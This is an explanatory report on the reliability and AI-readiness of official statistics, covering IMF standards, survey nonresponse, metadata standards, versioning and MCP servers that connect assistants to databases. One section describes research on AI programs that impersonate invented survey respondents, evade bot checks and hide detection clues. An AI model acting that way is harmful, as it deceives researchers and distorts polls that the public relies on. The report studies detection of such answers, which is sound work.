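The IMF began setting data standards in 1996, after investors lacked up-to-date figures during Mexico's 1994 financial crisis. Countries join voluntarily at one of three levels. The lowest makes recommendations, and the upper two, the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) and SDDS Plus, impose deadlines. Subscribers must publish consumer prices within 30 days of the end of the month, for example, and national accounts within 90 days of the end of the quarter. They must also announce release dates in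 advance. The IMF publishes an annual report on each subscriber's performance.

Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, an IMF working paper, turned those reports into a monthly index for 78 economies from 2006 to 2023. If the deadline for a type of data is L days and a country publishes it d days late, the score is

100 × (1 − d/L)

with a minimum of zero. Early publication earns nothing extra. A price index that comes out six days after its 30-day deadline scores 80.

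The average score was high and stable until 2016. It dropped around 2017, has been more volatile since, and has only partly recovered. Budget data arrived latest and deteriorated most, especially in countries where regional governments raise much of the tax. Advanced economies returned to their earlier level after the pandemic, but emerging economies did not, although they narrowed the gap in 2023.

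The drop is modest, with the global average staying between 92 and 99 throughout. Quast suggests that money is part of the cause. Growth in public spending was weakest around 2016 and 2017, and foreign aid for statistics in emerging economies fell between 2013 and 2017. Changes in spending on general public services also helped predict how punctual budget data would be up to three years later. But that category covers far more than statistics, and the test shows only that changes in spending tended to come before changes in punctuality.

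The IMF's data dissemination standards govern when and how a country publishes its statistics, but they do not certify that the numbers are right. Argentina subscribed to one of them, the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), throughout the years when it published false inflation rates.

### Rules that protect independence

Several rules in these codes are meant to keep ministers away from the numbers. The effectiveness of some is easier to establish than that of others.

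The rules on appointment and dismissal matter most when a figure is unwelcome. Since 2015, EU law has made the heads of national statistical offices solely responsible for methods and release dates, and required governments to appoint and dismiss them on professional grounds. There is little evidence that such laws work, because open confrontations are rare. The EU law did not stop a Greek court from convicting Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistical office, in 2017, and no US law stopped the president from dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025.

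Britain's National Statistician is the chief adviser on professional questions, including threats to independence, but the post had been vacant for six months when OSR reported in June 2026. OSR addressed most of its recommendations to the next National Statistician.

Fixed release dates make interference easier to see. British producers must publish a calendar 12 months ahead and normally release statistics at 9.30 on a weekday morning. If they change a date, they must announce the change promptly and explain it, so a minister cannot quietly delay an unfavourable figure. It would be hard to measure how many delays the rule has prevented.

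Limits on early access have the best evidence, because researchers could compare the periods before and after Britain changed its rule. Ministers and officials used to see ONS figures up to 24 hours before everyone else, until the ONS ended this in July 2017. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, in *Drift Begone!*, studied currency trading around the releases. Until the change, the pound tended to move in the direction of the news before publication, which suggests that someone was trading on leaked figures. Afterwards the pattern largely disappeared. The result concerns leaks to traders, but early access also gives ministers time to prepare their own account of a figure before anyone else can examine it. Other British departments may still give ministers up to 24 hours' early access.

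### Falling response to surveys

Independence does not help if too few people answer the questions. OSR's report gives response rates for many British household surveys, and most are far below their pre-pandemic levels.

| Survey | Earlier response | Recent response |
|---|---|---|
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | 70% (2018/19) | 46% (2024/25, provisional) |
| National Travel Survey | 54% (2019) | 32% (2024) |
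| Family Resources Survey | 50% (2018/19) | 31% (2024/25) |
| Wealth and Assets Survey | 65% (2014–16) | 29% (2022–24) |
| National Survey for Wales | 54% (2018/19) | 19% (2024/25) |
| Health Survey Northern Ireland | 53% (2018/19) | 49% (2024/25) |

Business surveys are doing better. ONS (2026) told OSR in May that their average response was approaching a historic high.

A low response rate makes estimates less precise, and it makes them wrong on average if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If r is the response rate, the resulting bias is

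bias = (1 − r) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

Agencies try to shrink the gap in the second bracket by weighting, which means giving more influence to answers from under-represented groups, such as the young. Weighting on age, sex and region cannot help if, among people of the same age, sex and region, those with jobs are less likely to answer.

The ONS tested for nonresponse bias by linking the Labour Force Survey to tax records of people on company payrolls. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, report that weighting with the payroll data would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. At that period's response rate of 16.7%, a bias of that size needs a gap of only about one percentage point between the employment rates of people who answered and people who did not. At the height of the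 pandemic, the survey overstated employment because employees were over-represented.

The new weighting would hardly change the employment rate for 2025. The response rate in early 2025 was still only 21.3%, so the same one-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would have left a bias of nearly 0.8 points. Non-respondents must have become more like respondents, and this reduced the bias more than the extra interviews did. The response rate alone is therefore a weak guide to how far off an estimate is. McKeown and Ayoubkhani describe the work as a proof of concept, and the ONS has not revised its published figures.

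### Survey answers written by AI

Language models can now fill in questionnaires. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that does this while posing as an invented person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of the standard checks meant to catch inattentive people and bots. He also calculated that before the 2024 US election, adding between 10 and 52 such answers, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven close national polls of about 1,500 people each.

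Researchers affiliated with Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, tried to measure how often people actually do what Westwood showed was possible. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), a newsletter on AI in official statistics, they examined about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms and flagged fewer than 1% as probably AI. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the share was about 16%, but those answers looked more like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

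Prolific's figure of under 1% comes from its own detector, and the company has a commercial interest in a low number. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI tools and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, but the tools tested were mostly ordinary chatbots. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily spot simple AI answers but do little better than guessing when a program imitates a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection, though a program can be instructed to hide any single clue. The figure is best read as the share of answers that were easy to recognise as AI-generated.

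In experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Someone who wants to cheat will choose or build a program that answers the survey without identifying itself as AI.

All this evidence comes from online surveys that recruit volunteers, mostly through opt-in panels. Anyone can join these panels, and one person with many accounts can collect many payments. For official household surveys, the agency draws a random sample from a register, such as Britain's list of postal addresses or a Nordic population register, and contacts only those selected. Fraudsters therefore cannot enter the sample by creating accounts.

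The remaining risk is that a household selected for a survey lets an AI assistant fill in the form. Each household can spoil only its own answers, so the damage would stay small unless many did this. Interviewers make it harder to use an assistant, but agencies are moving surveys online to save money and raise response rates, as the ONS plans to do with the Transformed Labour Force Survey. No one seems to have published an estimate of how common AI-written answers are in official surveys that draw their samples from a register.

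### What a label can tell a reader or an AI system

An accredited label means that OSR examined how a producer makes a statistic and found that it met the code, but it does not guarantee that the latest figure is correct. Britain's consumer price index was accredited when the ONS published a wrong inflation rate for April 2025. OSR's judgement can also go out of date without anyone noticing. OSR suspended Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics in February 2026 over data problems that affected everything published since 2015/16.

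Software may also have difficulty telling whether a figure is accredited. The badge appears at the top of a report or web page, so it is as easily lost in copying as INDEC's warning about its old figures. OSR's *Accredited Official Statistics Policy* says that accrediting a compendium, which gathers statistics from several sources, does not accredit each set inside it. A program could check OSR's published lists of accredited statistics and withdrawals, but it would have to match the name of a publication to the particular series it had retrieved.

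A missing badge is harder to interpret. Labour Force Survey estimates are now labelled "official statistics", as are figures that OSR has never assessed. The code requires producers to tell readers when a statistic has lost its accreditation, but an AI assistant that reads only the label would miss that notice.

Accreditation labels can help an AI assistant choose between conflicting figures, such as the British jobs figures of October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the Labour Force Survey put the number of employees 314,000 higher than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. The payroll series is accredited and the survey is not, so an assistant that checked the labels would report a fall. The ONS also advises relying on the payroll figures, because better response had probably inflated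 the survey's growth. But payroll records leave out the self-employed and cannot show who is looking for work, so an assistant asked about unemployment has to use the unaccredited survey.

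## Publishing figures so that software reads them correctly

A program can copy a statistic correctly while losing all the information published alongside it, such as an accreditation badge. US law requires federal agencies to publish data in machine-readable formats, which software can process without anyone retyping the data. The US Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) also asks agencies to make data "machine-understandable", so that software can determine what each number means.

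Software can open a spreadsheet and add up a column of percentages, which should not be added, because nothing marks them as percentages. Correct labels would prevent that mistake, but not all others. Piela, of Statistics Finland, writes in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Official Statistics and AI-Mediated Use* that software also needs information about how it may use a figure, such as whether it can compare two tables or should ask the user for more detail.

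### One unemployment rate, bare and described

Suppose an invented country publishes its unemployment rate like this:

| | Sep |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 6.3 |

Any spreadsheet program can open that file. The next table presents the same number in the form of an SDMX observation, with XX as the country's code, and shows what can go wrong when a field is missing.

| Field | Content | Wrong answer that becomes possible without it |
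|---|---|---|
| Frequency | M (monthly) | Software reports one month's rate as the average for the quarter |
| Area | XX (whole country) | It gives a region's rate as the national one |
| Sex | _T (both sexes) | It gives the rate for women as the rate for everyone |
| Age | Y15T74 (15 to 74) | It gives the youth rate, which is usually much higher |
| Seasonal adjustment | S (adjusted) | It compares an adjusted month with an unadjusted one and finds a rise that did not happen |
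| Reference period | 2026-09 | It presents September 2025 as the latest month |
| Unit | Per cent of the labour force | It calls 6.3% the share of all adults without work |
| Status | P (provisional) | It quotes a first estimate as final |
| Source | Labour force survey | It mixes the survey rate with a count of people registered as jobseekers |

The unit of a figure can be unclear even when most readers think they know it. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. If 630,000 people are unemployed in a labour force of 10 million, the rate is 6.3%. If the country has 15 million people aged 15 to 74, the same 630,000 are 4.2% of that age group. Both percentages are correct, and a file with the heading "Unemployment, %" could contain either.

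In SDMX, the frequency, area, sex, age and seasonal adjustment are dimensions. Together with the reference period, they identify exactly one observation. A program can join the dimension codes into a key, M.XX._T.Y15T74.S, and request only that series. The unit, status and source are attributes, which describe an observation without identifying it. A program that ignores the sex dimension will find three rates for September, which may reveal the error, but one that ignores the status will still find a single rate, with no sign of a problem.

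The World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025) reports that asking Google for the youth unemployment rates of Indonesia and Thailand three times within 15 minutes in February 2025 produced three different answers, none with a year. One credited the World Bank with a rate of 16.3% for Indonesia, but the bank's database gave 13.1% for 2023 and did not contain the 16.3% figure. The 13.1% is a modelled estimate from the International Labour Organization, so the 16.3% may have come from a national survey. Without the original source and the period, nobody can tell whether it was a real figure with the wrong label or an invented one.

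Complete metadata would not have shown which rate the user wanted. Piela gives the example "How has youth unemployment developed in recent years?", which nobody can answer without choosing an age group, a definition and a time span. An assistant that makes these choices without saying so may give a correct figure for a different question, so it should state its choices or ask the user.

### What SDMX, DCAT and schema.org each describe

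SDMX describes individual observations and the series they belong to. Several international bodies sponsor it, including the OECD, the UN and the World Bank. An agency publishes a data structure definition, which lists the dimensions and attributes of a dataset. It also publishes code lists, which define each code. Agencies can share code lists, so that Y15T74 means the same age group in all their files.

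Software cannot interpret a code without the code list. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in tables from Statistics Netherlands, which uses a different format from SDMX. A column on school size contains entries such as A041907, and only a separate metadata record shows that this means 101 to 201 pupils. Two tables may also define the same term differently. "Green energy" includes biomass in one Dutch table but not in another, and the column names would not show the difference.

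DCAT, the Data Catalog Vocabulary, is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing datasets in a catalogue. A DCAT record holds the title, publisher, licence, period covered, date of the last change and download address. It helps a program find the unemployment dataset and identify its publisher. The Commerce guidelines point out that DCAT does not describe the columns inside a file, though a record can link to a document that does. US agencies use their own version, DCAT-US.

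Schema.org is a vocabulary that the major search engines created for labelling the content of web pages. A publisher adds a hidden block of code stating, for instance, that the page presents a dataset on unemployment covering 2000 to 2026. Croissant, an extension of Schema.org from the engineering consortium MLCommons, also describes the dataset's files and columns. It is mainly meant to help developers load datasets for training models, which matters less to an agency that wants this month's unemployment rate reported correctly.

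An agency can use all three without writing everything three times. The World Bank recommends mapping statisticians' existing metadata to schema.org, and possibly to Croissant. The mapping has to carry over the details as well as the title. If "Unemployment rate, ages 15 to 74, seasonally adjusted" becomes "Unemployment rate", the search engine still lacks the age range and the seasonal adjustment, just as it would with the bare cell.

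### What the guidance tells agencies to do

The Commerce guidelines cover weather readings and patents as well as statistics. For an agency with a table to publish, the main steps are these:

1. Publish the table as a flat CSV or JSON file, without nested headings. Avoid PDF, which software often misreads, and do not publish only in Excel's format, because autocorrection can change the data.
2. Write a data dictionary that defines every column and gives its unit and margin of error. Explain which values are totals of others, so that software does not count people twice.
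3. Mark missing values in the standard way for the format. If an agency writes 999 in an empty cell, a program may include it in an average.
4. Fill in the catalogue record, including the version and the date of the next update. Enter a null value for anything unknown, because an omitted field looks the same as a forgotten one.
5. Offer both an API and a direct download, with identical data and metadata.
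6. Help crawlers find the pages with a sitemap and consistent web addresses. Check that the site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid, does not exclude the data.
7. Write test questions with correct answers, and work with AI developers so that their products favour official sources.

The department published this advice as a PDF, a format that software can misread. It left a checklist or score for AI-readiness to future work, so agencies that follow the advice have no such measure to show their progress.

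*AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proposes an experiment to test this advice. The paper was written for the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of statisticians from US agencies. An agency would first ask several chatbots for figures such as the latest unemployment rate, and record their errors and sources. It would then improve one or two important data products so that every API response included definitions, units and the time of the last update. It could also add an MCP server or support for simple requests such as "give me the latest value". Finally, it would repeat the test and share the results with other agencies.

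The paper contains no results, and its design doesn't account for changes in the AI models. Companies may release new models between the two tests, and answers could improve for that reason alone. An agency could allow for this by also testing a data product it had left unchanged.

International work is at an earlier stage. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has a group on modernising official statistics, and Lester's *Modernising official statistics through international engagement* lists "AI-ready dissemination" among the group's projects for 2026. The project aims to prepare statistical products for use by outside AI systems, but the announcement gives no steps. The DDI Alliance's *Upcoming UNECE Workshop on Supporting Standards May 26 to 28* shows that statisticians are still discussing how SDMX, DCAT and related standards should work with AI. SDMX's sponsors have promised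 to test new technologies together.

### Making an old value recognisable as old

Suppose the invented country revises its September rate from 6.3% to 6.5% a month after first publishing it. If the agency simply overwrites the cell, nobody can check whether 6.3% was ever official. If it keeps both numbers without dates, software may pick either. A better table records when each value was current:

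| Reference period | Value | Status | Official from | Official until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 6.3 | Provisional | 15 October 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| September 2026 | 6.5 | Revised | 16 November 2026 | Still current |

ALFRED, the archive that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs alongside FRED, stores each value with the first and last dates on which it was current. BEA's estimate of 1.6% for US growth in the first quarter of 2026 was current from 28 May to 24 June. A program that requests the series as it stood on 10 June should get 1.6, while one that doesn't specify a date gets the latest value. A fact-checker can use the archive to check whether a figure was current when a politician quoted it.

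An agency without such an archive can keep each release as a separate file with a version number and a note of what changed. The Commerce guidelines recommend both, along with a persistent identifier, which is a reference that keeps working when the website changes. Each dataset then needs one address that always leads to the latest release and a separate address for each dated release. If an assistant links only to the latest release, a user who follows the link next month may find a different number from the one in the answer. A link to the dated release will lead to the same number, but that number may be out of date, so the page needs a prominent notice and a link to its replacement. The ONS's outdated page of 1973 growth rates had no such protection when ChatGPT cited it, and it looked almost identical to the current page.

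Status flags help with changes other than routine revisions. In 2023, Statistics Netherlands changed how it calculates electricity prices in its consumer price index, and SDMX has a code for such a break in a series. A flag on each Argentine inflation rate from 2007 to 2015 would be harder to lose than a general warning on INDEC's website. The World Bank also suggests explaining unusual but correct values, such as Chad's exchange rate, which jumped in 1994 because the currency lost half its value. Error-checking software might otherwise discard the jump.

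A flag on a copied figure doesn't change when the agency revises the original. A website that copied 6.3% with the word "provisional" in October will still show both in December, after the agency has replaced the number. The publication date is more useful because it lets a reader identify which release to compare with the current one. A digital signature also can't show that a file is still current, only that it is genuine. *(Part 1) Friday Seminar on Emerging Issues* (2026), a UN Statistical Commission event notice, includes vintage in its definition of AI-readiness, under which users should receive official data with a clear indication of their source and version.

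### Tables that appear only after a script runs

Many statistical websites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that requests the data from a server and fills in the table. A visitor sees the unemployment rate within a second or two, but a crawler that does not run scripts receives only the title, the menus and an empty space. If the site also uses a script to add its schema.org block, the crawler does not receive that either.

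Search engines such as Google can run scripts, but many AI crawlers read only what the server sends first. Assistants that operate a full browser can wait for a script to load a table, but they still have to choose the right area and period from its menus.

An agency can check its pages by turning off scripts in a browser and reloading. If the headline figure disappears, the simplest fix is to state it in a sentence in the page's HTML, such as "The unemployment rate was 6.5% in September 2026 (seasonally adjusted, ages 15 to 74, revised 16 November 2026)." The page can link to the CSV file and the API below that sentence, and keep the interactive table for people who want it.

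### Whether richer metadata improves answers

Organisations that promote metadata standards say the standards help. SDMX's business case claims that the standard improves the output of language models, and a Eurostat presentation, *Generative AI for Dissemination* (2026), says it provides the structure for consistent results. Few measurements exist, and the most relevant one comes from one small experiment.

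*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* compared answers with and without metadata. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 requests for Eurostat data, three times each under both conditions. Without metadata, it received only the request, the name of the dataset and the required output format. With metadata, it also received a card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units, but not the answer. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 27.8% without the card to 51.1% with it, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 38). Cases where the program selected the wrong slice of the data, such as the wrong age group, fell from 39 out of 90 to 4.

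Unit errors rose from 2 to 7 with the card, but this does not mean the card confused the model. The scoring recorded only the first fault in each answer, so unit errors could be recorded only once the model had chosen the right data. The gain may also be an underestimate, because a safety filter rejected 15 programs written with the card, and none written without it, for loading a harmless standard module.

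When the model had both the card and up to three attempts, its score rose to 76.7%. Error messages made no difference to that result, so the benefit came from trying again. About one in five of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer, with no sign of an error.

The experiment used one model and seven datasets. Without the card, the model had to write its program before seeing any of the codes. An assistant that can look up the codes itself would probably gain less from a card, provided that the agency has published a code list. The experiment compared a card with no card, so it cannot show whether SDMX works better than another well-documented format.

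Lageweg and colleagues tested four models on questions about more than 2,000 Dutch and English tables from Statistics Netherlands. All the models received metadata, so the results show only how well they did with it. Even with the right tables, no model got more than 16% of its answers fully correct. That figure understates their performance, because in 17% to 53% of cases the model found exactly the right values but arranged the columns differently from the answer sheet. The models selected exactly the right data for 31% (Llama 4) to 70% (GPT-6) of questions, which is a fairer measure.

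Finding the right table was a separate problem. The best search method placed all the necessary tables among its top five results for 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones. Some regional tables differ only in the year they cover, so their descriptions look almost the same. *Keywords are not always the key* (2025) found that, in searches on open-data portals, descriptions written by a language model worked better than the publishers' own, which were often sparse. The study measured whether people could find a dataset, so a description that did well could still misstate what the dataset contains.

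Tests on business data gave results similar to those of the Eurostat experiment. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a short document defining its terms. According to *GROUND* (2026), the document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, and with it, the models did not differ significantly. Cube, a company that sells software for managing such definitions, published the comparison on its blog.

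The evidence for adding schema.org markup to web pages is much weaker. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (Volpini, Raad and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pages from four business websites. Average accuracy rose from 3.62 to 3.89 out of 5, though the paper elsewhere gives the gain as 0.17, not 0.27. Pages that also had a plain-language summary and visible links scored 4.69. The researchers work for WordLift, which sells this kind of service. They took the correct answers from the same structured data they used to build the improved pages, which probably inflated the gain to 4.69.

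Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, analysed about two million citations by ChatGPT, Claude and two Google products. Pages with structured data seemed to get more citations, but the advantage disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared pages on the same website. Well-known sites tend to have both structured data and citations. The study covered business software and included only pages with at least two citations, so it cannot show whether structured data helps a page get its first citation. The clearest finding was that assistants more often cited pages whose words matched those in users' questions. This gives a statistical agency a reason to put "unemployment rate" in a page title that now contains only the name of a survey.

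*Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026), a seminar summary from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, reports that the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation are developing an open-source tool to measure how accurately models answer with AI-ready data. The tool may provide a better test for official statistics.

### What this costs a small agency

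Published cost figures for small agencies are hard to find. Computing is cheap, at least for testing. All 360 runs in the Eurostat experiment cost about $6.48 in model fees. The expensive part is staff time, because people who know what the figures mean have to write definitions, match local codes to international ones and update both when a survey changes.

Small offices often need outside help to start. According to a Pacific statement in a United Nations transcript, Fiji and Samoa launched SDMX-based data portals in 2025 with support from the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific and the Asian Development Bank. Kiribati, Nauru and Vanuatu planned similar portals for 2026. The World Bank has called for a coordinated programme of technical support for poorer countries, and points to existing tools such as its own Metadata Editor and the OECD's .Stat Suite. These tools reduce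 software costs, but an office still needs someone to run the portal after the project money ends. In Latin America, ECLAC's *Readiness of data and metadata for Artificial Intelligence* sets out a plan to compare the standards and try the recommended one on a single office's indicators, which could save other offices from repeating the work.

A language model can draft the descriptions, but this may save less time in languages other than English. Lageweg and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to draft their test questions and found the Dutch drafts much less reliable than the English ones, so experts had to correct more of them. Piela suggests saving experts' time for decisions that affect how people interpret a figure, rather than having them review every field.

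On the evidence so far, an office with one statistician to spare should start with its ten or so most requested series. It can give each series a page with the latest figure in plain text, a dated CSV file, and a short card explaining the codes and units. The document that helped the models with retail data was only four kilobytes, or roughly 600 words. The office can move to a full SDMX portal later, using the same definitions.

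## Connecting AI assistants to official databases

A well-described series helps an assistant's users only if the assistant opens it. An agency can let assistants send requests directly to its database instead of relying on a search engine to find the right page. The language model works out from the user's question which series, area and period to request, software sends the request, and the database returns the number.

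In tests, the IMF and the Urban Institute found that models interpret loosely worded questions well but recall exact values badly. A database cannot interpret a question, but it returns the same value for the same request until the agency revises it. A model that looks figures up in the database should rarely invent one or repeat an old one. It can still request the wrong series or garble the number in its answer.

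The IMF makes a stronger claim for its own tool, StatGPT. Tebrake and colleagues promise users "the exact published figures, every time". Padma Hurree Gobin, also of the IMF, gives the reason in a 2024 presentation: "No hallucinations since you are generating a query that you control."

### One question through StatGPT

The IMF developed StatGPT with EPAM, a software company. In November 2024, EPAM (2024) announced a version for testing by the organisations that sponsor SDMX and by selected national statistical offices. A public preview followed in June 2026.

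One of the example questions in Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, a guide to a website that runs StatGPT, is "Show the unemployment rate in the US over the last 5 years." StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a technical description stored with the program's code, lists six steps for handling such a request:

1. The software puts the question into a standard form.
2. It picks out the country and the period.
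3. It searches the available indicators by keyword and by meaning, and a language model reasons about the candidates.
4. It chooses a dataset that contains the indicator.
5. It checks that the database has values for that country and period.
6. It sends the SDMX request and formats the data that come back.

The user gets a table or chart with the source, a link to the original dataset and a list of the processing steps. Filters for country, indicator and period let the user correct a wrong choice without rewording the question. Less can break because the model fills in the fields of a prepared request, whereas the coding agents in the Eurostat test had to write their own programs.

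The sixth step is mechanical, but the earlier ones involve choices that change the answer. The guide's example takes the rate from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* database, which gives annual values, and those for the latest years may be estimates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate monthly. The guide's filters also run from January 2020 to December 2025, which gives six annual values when the question asked for five years.

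A second example in the guide is the request "Give me the data on Japan's government debt for 2023". Two datasets could match it, so StatGPT prompts the user to choose one. The first gives government debt in yen and as a percentage of GDP, and StatGPT recommends it to anyone who is unsure. StatGPT describes the second as "Detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities". The user in the example picks the second, and StatGPT then prompts for the countries in which Japan holds these investments, suggesting the United States, Germany or China.

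The second dataset therefore covers other governments' bonds owned by Japanese holders, not Japan's government debt. A user who chose it because "detailed" sounded more thorough would receive exact, published figures that do not answer the question. A clarifying question helps only if someone who does not already know the datasets can understand the options. In the guide, StatGPT also did not ask whether the user wanted gross or net debt, which can differ widely.

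### One question through an MCP server

StatGPT is a complete product with its own website. An agency that wants ChatGPT or Claude to query its database can instead publish an MCP server, a program that offers assistants a set of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, and usually passes requests to the agency's existing API. The AI company Anthropic released the MCP standard in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation linked to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also support it, so an agency can write one server for many assistants.

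*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues) follows a question about the local health estimates in CDC PLACES through such a server. The user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018.

1. The assistant's software gives the model the question along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model finds a tool called get_cdc_places_data, whose description says that it fetches data from PLACES.
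3. The model works out the inputs: the year 2018, the measure code DENTIST and the county level.
4. The server turns those inputs into an API request.
5. The database returns the matching record, and the server passes it back.
6. The model writes the answer in the chat.

The model makes its choices in steps 2 and 3 and could miscopy the number in step 6. The server handles the technical part, where the model is weak. For example, PLACES publishes most estimates two years after the survey, but models without a server tended to look for 2022 data in the 2022 release. People who know the dataset can build this timing rule into the server once.

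FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* describes a live comparison that Bella Mendoza, one of the researchers, ran in early 2026. She asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many adults in Worcester County slept too little in 2018. Without the server, Claude searched the web, failed to open the dataset and explained how she could look up the figure herself. With the server, it immediately gave the rate, with a confidence interval and the county's population.

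Larger collections need more than one request. India's statistics ministry splits the job into four tools on its server, according to MoSPI's *eSankhyiki MCP Server*. The model lists the datasets, browses the indicators in one of them, fetches the permitted filters, and then requests data, so it has the codes before it needs to use them.

### The US Digital Corps trial

Mendoza's demonstration came out of the US Digital Corps trial of July and August 2025, the fullest published test of MCP servers on official data. The team used two datasets. PLACES is fairly simple, with flat tables on a platform that many government sites share. USAspending combines more than 400 sources on federal contracts, grants and loans, and its API has over a hundred endpoints, each for one type of request.

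In the first round, on 24 July, the team asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (Flash 2.5) 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending, ten times each. Six questions on each dataset asked for specific values, and the rest were about methods or required comparisons. When asked for PLACES values, ChatGPT mostly gave wrong numbers, while Gemini declined to answer 63% of the time. Both answered every USAspending methods question correctly.

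The second round, on 28 July, tested whether the wording of the questions had caused the errors. The testers asked ChatGPT the six value questions for each dataset in seven ways. Some versions asked for sources or named the dataset, and others asked ChatGPT to write the API request itself, with or without a link to the documentation. Only 17% of the API requests it wrote were valid. In the last version, the testers pasted in the reply that the database would have sent, and ChatGPT found the right value every time. This version covered only 12 questions and the testers had already chosen the right data, so it shows that ChatGPT could read a database reply, but not that it could have requested one.

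For the third round, on 1 August, the team built a server for each dataset and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the servers. Claude was the only assistant they could connect to a server at the time. They wrote ten new questions for PLACES. The USAspending server covered only a dozen endpoints, so they separated the 19 questions it could answer from the three it could not.

The trial report gives several baseline figures, which differ because they describe different models and questions.

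| Accuracy | Model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on USAspending, 2.1% on PLACES | ChatGPT and Gemini | Specific values, first round |
| 5% and 0% | ChatGPT and Gemini separately | Specific values, first round |
| 4.2% | ChatGPT | Specific values, with reworded prompts |
| 18% | Claude without a server | Third round, all types |
| 95% | Claude with a server | Third round, all types |

The first two rows do not quite agree. Two models answering six questions ten times each produce 120 answers. Two correct answers would be 1.7% and three would be 2.5%, so the 2.1% must have been counted some other way. The difference matters little in practice because all of these figures are close to zero.

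Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Their figures appear to be unweighted averages of Claude's scores on the two datasets. With the servers, Claude got all ten PLACES questions and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions (89.5%) right, for an average of 94.75%. Without them, it got none of the PLACES questions and seven of the 19 USAspending questions (36.8%) right, for an average of 18.4%.

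FedScoop compared the 2.1% and 0% that ChatGPT and Gemini scored on the hardest questions with the 95% that Claude scored on a mixture of easier and harder questions. The comparison is uneven because seven of the 19 USAspending questions in that mixture were about methods, a type that ChatGPT and Gemini had answered perfectly without a server. *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026) says that accuracy improved "by 95%", but it rose from 18% to 95%, or by 77 percentage points.

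The average also leaves out the three USAspending questions that the server did not cover. Accuracy on those did not improve. If Claude got all three wrong, its overall score was 27 out of 32, or 84%.

The samples are small, with ten questions for PLACES and 19 for USAspending, however often the team repeated them. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100% for PLACES and from 69% to 97% for USAspending. The number of repetitions on PLACES is unclear, because the text gives ten and the caption of the results chart gives five. The team built the servers, wrote PLACES questions to suit the tools and marked the answers, all of which favour a high score.

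Even so, the servers made a large difference. Without them, Claude gave no answer to any PLACES question and usually replied that it could not retrieve data from USAspending. The servers therefore mostly replaced refusals with correct answers, so users gained more in convenience than in protection from wrong numbers. Letting a model operate the website like a human visitor worked less well. In one USAspending test, such an agent took more than 16 minutes, set the wrong filters and gave a wrong answer, while the server supplied the right one in about a minute.

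### What agencies offer now

Statistical offices and data portals have begun to run such servers for the public.

| Operator | Coverage | Available from | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's statistics ministry | Seven statistical products at launch | 6 February 2026 (beta) | Hosted address |
| Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia | Over 1,000 general tables, foreign trade and job vacancies | Running in 2026 | Three hosted addresses |
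| data.gouv.fr, France's open data portal | Datasets listed on the portal | By December 2025 | Hosted address, or the user's own computer |
| US Census Bureau | Part of the bureau's data | By early 2026 | Code that users set up themselves |
| Google Data Commons | Public datasets that Google has linked together | 24 September 2025 | Hosted since 9 February 2026 |

India's seven products include the consumer price index and the main labour force survey, according to Business Today's *National Statistics Office unveils MCP to plug official data directly into AI* (2026). The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* offers broader coverage, with data going back to 1920, free and without registration, on government-run computers.

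An official server may also supply figures that are not official statistics in the usual sense. One of Latvia's three servers analyses vacancies from four job portals, and an assistant could quote a salary from it as though it came from an earnings survey. France's portal lists datasets of many kinds. Users can tell from the server who is distributing the data, but they still need metadata that identifies what the figure is.

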